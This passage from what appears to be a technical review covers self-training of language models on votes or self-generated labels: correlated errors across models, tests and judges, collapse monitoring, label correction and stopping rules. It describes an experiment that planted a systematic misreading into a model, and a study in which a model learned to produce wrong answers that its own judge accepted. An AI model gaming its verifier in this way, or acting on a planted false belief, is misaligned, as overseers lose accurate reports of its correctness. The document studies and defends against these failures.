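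The researchers had planned to recognise neighbours by comparing the proposer's program with the original model's. Both readings give the same count when the limit is absent, so the researchers took agreement between the programs as a sign that the proposer had left it out. But the programs also agreed when the specification excluded the limit, and every checkable task selected this way contained it. One run kept these tasks even when all eight of the solver's answers matched the key, and trained on 51 to 83 such tasks per round, so the model practised leaving out the limit.

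After three rounds, the two runs got 14% and 10% correct on the main test, compared with 58% and 28% for the ordinary strong runs. The wrongly selected tasks may have slowed the second run, but both runs also had fewer requests for tasks that could correct the mistake. Since neither run trained on a real neighbour, the experiment doesn't show whether neighbours would stop the overcounting. A script that looked for the limit in each list would have caught the problem before training.

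The original model did better on the same requests, leaving out the limit in 46 of 170 checkable tasks (27%), so the planted model's failure to leave it out came from the planting. But of the 124 tasks where the original model kept the limit, 67 had a clause of one of these two kinds. A proposer may therefore change the wording instead of the input even without a planted mistake.

### Whether another model makes different mistakes

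Developers don't usually have a copy of their model that is known to lack a particular mistake. The obvious substitute is a program written by a different model. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test this, but other experiments suggest that it would help less than it would if the two models' mistakes were independent.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write programs from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them. A vote among three programs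 still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop is due to one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when one model wrote all three. The programs' failures overlapped more on boundary inputs, such as the largest permitted value. This suggests that voting is less likely to catch mistakes like misreading "at most", which show up only at the boundary.

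Models also share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that the errors a model repeats in every sample tend to be specific to that model. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

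### Tests and judges that repeat the mistake

A second program is less useful if its author has seen the first. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026, *On the risk of coding before testing*) collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step or verify their tests didn't close the gap. Giving them the description along with the code barely helped, which suggests they relied mainly on the code. In the "at most" example, a model that has read a program with "less than" may write a test that expects 2.

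*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured this more directly. Among tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code, 3.84% confirmed the fault and 2.98% exposed it. The second program in the planted-belief study avoided this influence because the original model worked from the specification without seeing the proposer's program. But even tests written without the code miss most faults, based on the 25% figure.

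Judges can share mistakes in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou trained a model to produce answers that the same model would accept as correct without a reference answer. On grade-school mathematics, with the model's reasoning deliberately restricted, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one run, a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

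When the judge was told only to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before comparing cut that to about 1%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, and this remedy works when the judge would get the question right but is swayed by the answer it is shown. A judge that misreads "at most" would commit to 2 and reject the correct 4. Committing first gave slightly worse results for a small judge on coding problems, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

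The number of judges therefore says little without a measure of how far their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the formula

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right over 90% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones increased its independence, but the three leading models alone had a more accurate majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%). A more independent panel isn't always a better one.

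The overlap can also change as the trained model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used the same judge to check models of different sizes. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, although the larger model made fewer mistakes.

### Counting tasks at each gate

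A team can check labels for a known mistake by writing two short functions, one that computes the correct answer and one that computes the answer the mistake would give. If the mistake is reading "at most" as "less than", the only difference is that the first function uses ≤ and the second uses <.

1. Run both functions on every generated input and count the tasks on which they differ. These tasks expose the mistake.
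2. Compare the key with both results. Count separately the keys that are correct, those that repeat the mistake, and those that are wrong in some other way.
3. Among the tasks with correct keys, count those that the pass band keeps.
4. Count the neighbours, on which the two functions agree, and how many of them reach training.

Someone also has to read a sample of the specifications, since the functions rely on "at most" having its usual meaning. The table gives first-round counts from one run of each kind, with strong planting used for the planted mistakes.

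| Mistake and source of the key | Tasks that expose it | Keys that contradict it | Tasks kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most", own program | 431 | 0 | 22, of which 21 had the misread key |
| "At most", original model's program | 431 | about 380 | 9 |
| Counting from zero, original model's program | 428 | 395 | 1 |
| Rounding in Python, execution | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| Division in Python, execution | 128 | 128 | 92 |

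For the first row, the team needs a different key writer. For the second and third, it needs a way to produce more correct attempts, since better keys would add few tasks. If the first count were near zero, the team would need to supply inputs itself, for example from a script.

The counts show where correction is blocked but don't predict how fast it proceeds once it starts. One run reached 58% correct after 123 corrective "at most" tasks, while another was still at 10% after 112. All these runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model and at most six rounds of training, so the balance between the gates may differ in larger systems.

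To find mistakes that nobody has identified yet, a team can run programs written by two different models on the same tasks and have people examine the cases where the outputs differ. This won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

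## Monitoring a run, adding true labels and deciding when to stop

When a model trains on majority votes, its average reward is the average share of answers that match the vote. Charts of the reward and the vote share therefore show the same quantity, and neither measures whether the answers are correct. In experiments by He and colleagues, the reward rose both in the stable run on 32 problems and in the collapsed run on 17,000.

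A falling reward can also be misleading. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the solver new questions every ten steps, and its reward dropped sharply each time because the new questions were harder. A flat reward is ambiguous too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes runs in which the reward lagged 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real progress. It advises against using the training score alone to stop a run or choose a checkpoint.

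The reward is more useful for monitoring when it comes from outside the model. In one run described in *LEGO-RL* (2026), an ordinary reward chart was enough to show a coding agent's collapse. Its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps, and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014.

### What to record at each checkpoint

| Measurement | Warning sign | Harmless explanation, or what it misses |
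|---|---|---|
| Training reward | It rises while trusted accuracy stalls or falls | It also rises when the model improves |
| Accuracy on a small trusted set | It falls by more than the margin of error | It misses faults on kinds of question the set lacks |
| Audited label accuracy | It falls between checkpoints | The questions may have become harder |
| Vote share and share of unanimous groups | Most groups are unanimous | The model may have mastered the questions |
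| Entropy | It falls quickly | It also falls in training on true answers |
| Response length | It shrinks or grows suddenly | The questions may need shorter or longer solutions |
| Share of different questions with the same answer | One answer spreads across unrelated questions | Some answers, such as 0 and 2, are common anyway |

The share of unanimous groups helps explain a flat reward. If many groups are still mixed, *What Broke & Why* treats the flat stretch as a lag and recommends waiting. If most groups are unanimous, it recommends continuing when held-out accuracy is improving, and changing the questions, the reward or the grouping when accuracy is flat.

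A program can detect a shared answer by comparing how often each final answer wins the vote with how often it is correct in the trusted set. If 0 is correct for 3% of the trusted questions but wins 20% of the votes, something is probably wrong. In one collapsed run by Hwang and Hwang, the model's most likely answer to every question was the same letter, and accuracy was 12%. This check can't catch every collapse, as Ding's small networks showed.

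If the model also writes the questions, their length and variety need tracking together. When Yu, Liang and colleagues reran R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps and then recovered. The recovery was mostly due to length, because the questions had become much longer and longer texts contain more different word pairs.

### Gradual decline, shortening and repetition

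The most useful warning sign depends on the reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty (distance of the next-token distribution from uniform) | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Low entropy at each token | Responses filled with repetition |
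| Average log-probability of the tokens | Responses filled with repetition |

Responses get shorter because the reward is the product of their token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token response has a probability of about 0.005, and a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003. The shorter response receives nearly 200 times the reward, even if it leaves out half the solution.

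He et al. suggest correcting the probability reward for length, for example by averaging the log-probabilities, but averaging encourages padding instead. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 100 repeated tokens with a log-probability of −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.26. The averaged reward is one of the two that led to repetition, so the correction may only replace one fault with another.

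Response length and a count of repeated phrases can therefore reveal the failures of three of these rewards. The gradual decline under majority voting may not change either measure, so detecting it early requires questions with trusted answers.

### Using collapse to compare models

He and colleagues also use collapse to estimate which models will benefit most from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train each model on majority votes and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy (the share of rewards that agree with the true answers) drops below 1%.

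The experiment covered seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models. For comparison, each model was also trained on about 17,000 problems with true answers, and its gain on AIME 2024 was measured. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from this training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its gain at least as well as a common alternative, which compares the model's success rate in 256 attempts with its success rate in one.

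With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that these runs needed 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed for the full training runs.

Training needs no true labels, but the test does, contrary to what they say, because reward accuracy can't be calculated without true answers. A team without an answer key would need labels for at least a sample of the questions.

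The results also fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 steps and 112 to 195 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models. Whether the test can rank two similar models is less certain. It also doesn't predict when a run with other settings will collapse, or how much a model will gain outside mathematics. It doesn't identify the best checkpoint either, because the model has probably been getting worse for some time when reward accuracy falls below 1%.

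### Choosing which labels to correct

*When Self-Belief Misleads* examines how far a limited number of true labels can prevent collapse. The study trained three Qwen3 models on true labels, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones masked so that wrongly labelled questions had no effect on training.

The models trained on all the votes improved and then deteriorated rapidly. Label accuracy was already falling before the sharp decline, so regular audits are worth doing. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse, although masking also removes many of the hardest questions, which may help too.

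Some wrong labels are more worth correcting than others. The researchers measure a label's effect by its corrective advantage gap, the distance between the GRPO advantages under the vote and those under the true answer:

gap = √(sum over all answers of (true advantage − vote advantage)²)

The table gives the gap for several groups of eight answers. The second row is the earlier example in which the answer 12 beat the correct answer, 15.

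| Votes for the wrong winner | Correct answers in the group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is largest when a large majority outvotes a correct answer. If none of the eight answers is correct, the true label gives them all the same reward and so prevents the harmful update, but dropping the question also prevents it without needing a true label. If all eight answers make the same mistake, the gap is zero because neither label produces an update.

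Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, has to estimate it before requesting a label:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right, using the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses.
2. The questions with the most reliable votes, 10 to 25% of the batch in the mathematics runs on Qwen3, keep their pseudo-labels. Less certain votes get less weight.
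3. For the other questions, a second classifier estimates how many of the losing answers are right, and a program calculates the expected gap.
4. The questions with the largest expected gaps get true labels, up to a budget of 20%.
5. The remaining questions, more than half the batch, have no effect on training.

The new true labels also train the classifiers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

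| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE with 20% true labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The difference was much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The 8B model scored 12.4% before training, 9.4% after training on votes, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all true labels.

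Part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding bad votes. The run that added true labels to randomly chosen questions kept the votes on the other 80%, and it did better when the researchers trained only on the true labels. Even choosing the questions by their actual gaps gave the 8B model a score of only 39.5 when the run kept all the other votes. The choice of questions still matters, because CARE did worse when it chose which questions to label at random.

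The budget is larger than it sounds because it applies to each batch, so two passes through 17,398 questions allow about 7,000 label requests. With a 40% budget, the 1.7B model matched the same model trained on all the true labels. The study's stated goal is to maximise the score of the best checkpoint, but that score doesn't show how far a run falls afterwards. Finding that checkpoint in practice takes more trusted answers.

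### Adding human data during or after self-training

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's generated questions with a set of human-labelled mathematics problems and then mixed the two. The averages below come from their scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on individual benchmarks.

| Training data | Seven mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 31.1 |
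| Both | 51.0 | 33.1 |

Training on R-Zero's questions first and then on the human-labelled problems worked better than mixing the two. It scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labelled problems alone, though some of this gain may come from the additional training.

Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, uses human data throughout the run. Its proposer receives up to five human examples before it writes a question, and its solver trains on both human and generated questions. The human examples come from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The reported scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

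| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| *SPICE*, with answers from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The 1% sample is still about 2,300 questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the human data helped mainly by guiding the proposer or by giving the solver true labels. *SPICE* did better than the 1% version at both sizes, so documents may be a good substitute when human answers are scarce.

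Simply adding unlabelled problems to a small labelled set may not improve results. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems and reached an average of 39.4% on mathematics benchmarks. With 3,000 more problems labelled by vote, the average was 39.2%. Their method first trains on the labelled problems alone and records how the vote share on each unlabelled problem changes. It then adds the unlabelled problems whose vote shares change much as the success rates on the labelled problems do. This raised the average to 42.6%, close to the 43.1% from 4,000 true labels.

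With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the model scored 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for training on 45,000 true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor model for judging small differences because it improves even with random rewards. But a Llama model also kept improving with this method, while training without labels collapsed within tens of steps. The method can still accept a wrong answer if that answer's share of the vote grows at the usual pace.

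A few true labels can also show where votes are safe to use. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled questions by the model's uncertainty, obtains true answers for a sample spread across the ranking, and uses the accuracy in each part to set cut-offs. It drops questions the model has probably mastered, uses pseudo-labels for the middle group and sends the most uncertain questions to annotators. CARE would skip some of those, since a true label helps little on a question where every answer is wrong.

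### A stopping procedure

Before the run, the team sets aside two sets of questions with checked answers. It uses one to choose checkpoints and the other only for the final score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. Both sets should include questions similar to known mistakes, and neither should appear in the training data or the proposer's prompt.

Using the same questions at every checkpoint makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the model answers 500 trusted questions, and between two checkpoints it loses 45 correct answers and gains 20. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3. With 500 new questions at each checkpoint, the margin would be about 6. Each test takes 500 responses, about as many as a single training step with 64 questions and eight answers to each.

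In this invented run, the team uses 500 trusted questions and audits 200 new labels every 50 steps.

| Step | Reward (average vote share) | Trusted accuracy | Audited label accuracy | Entropy | Response length (tokens) | Most common answer's share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 48% | 66% | 0.62 | 610 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 55% | 68% | 0.48 | 640 | 4% |
| 150 | 0.71 | 58% | 64% | 0.35 | 620 | 5% |
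| 200 | 0.82 | 53% | 51% | 0.21 | 600 | 9% |
| 250 | 0.94 | 31% | 27% | 0.08 | 580 | 38% |

At step 150 the team should continue, because trusted accuracy is still rising and a 4-point fall in label accuracy is well within the error of two samples of 200. At step 200 the reward is the highest so far, but trusted accuracy has fallen by 5 ± 3 points and label accuracy by 13 ± 10. The team should repeat the trusted test and, if the fall is still there, return to step 150. The last row shows the damage from waiting another 50 steps. Response length gives no warning at any point, and the most common answer's share becomes alarming only after accuracy has started to fall.

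| Reading | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Trusted accuracy is rising, or is flat while many groups are mixed and the labels hold up | Continue, and save the checkpoint |
| Trusted accuracy is flat and label accuracy is falling | Relabel: drop doubtful votes and spend true labels where some answers are probably right |
| Trusted accuracy is flat, the labels are sound, and most groups are unanimous or the questions repeat | Refresh the questions |
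| Trusted accuracy has fallen, and a second test confirms it | Return to the best checkpoint and correct the cause before resuming |
| Trusted accuracy falls again after the correction, or the labelling budget has run out | Stop, and keep the best checkpoint |

Relabelling by vote has to start from a checkpoint before the decline, because a collapsed model will give the same wrong answers again. Resuming with the same questions, labels and settings will probably lead to the same decline, so the team needs to change at least one of them.

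*What Broke & Why* recommends patience when the reward is flat, but waiting is riskier once trusted accuracy has fallen. Returning to the last good checkpoint too early loses at most the steps taken since it was saved. Testing every 50 steps may be too infrequent. In experiments by He and colleagues, the least stable setting collapsed within 20 steps and the most stable lasted about 1,000, so a short trial run with the intended settings is a better guide to how often to test than any fixed interval.
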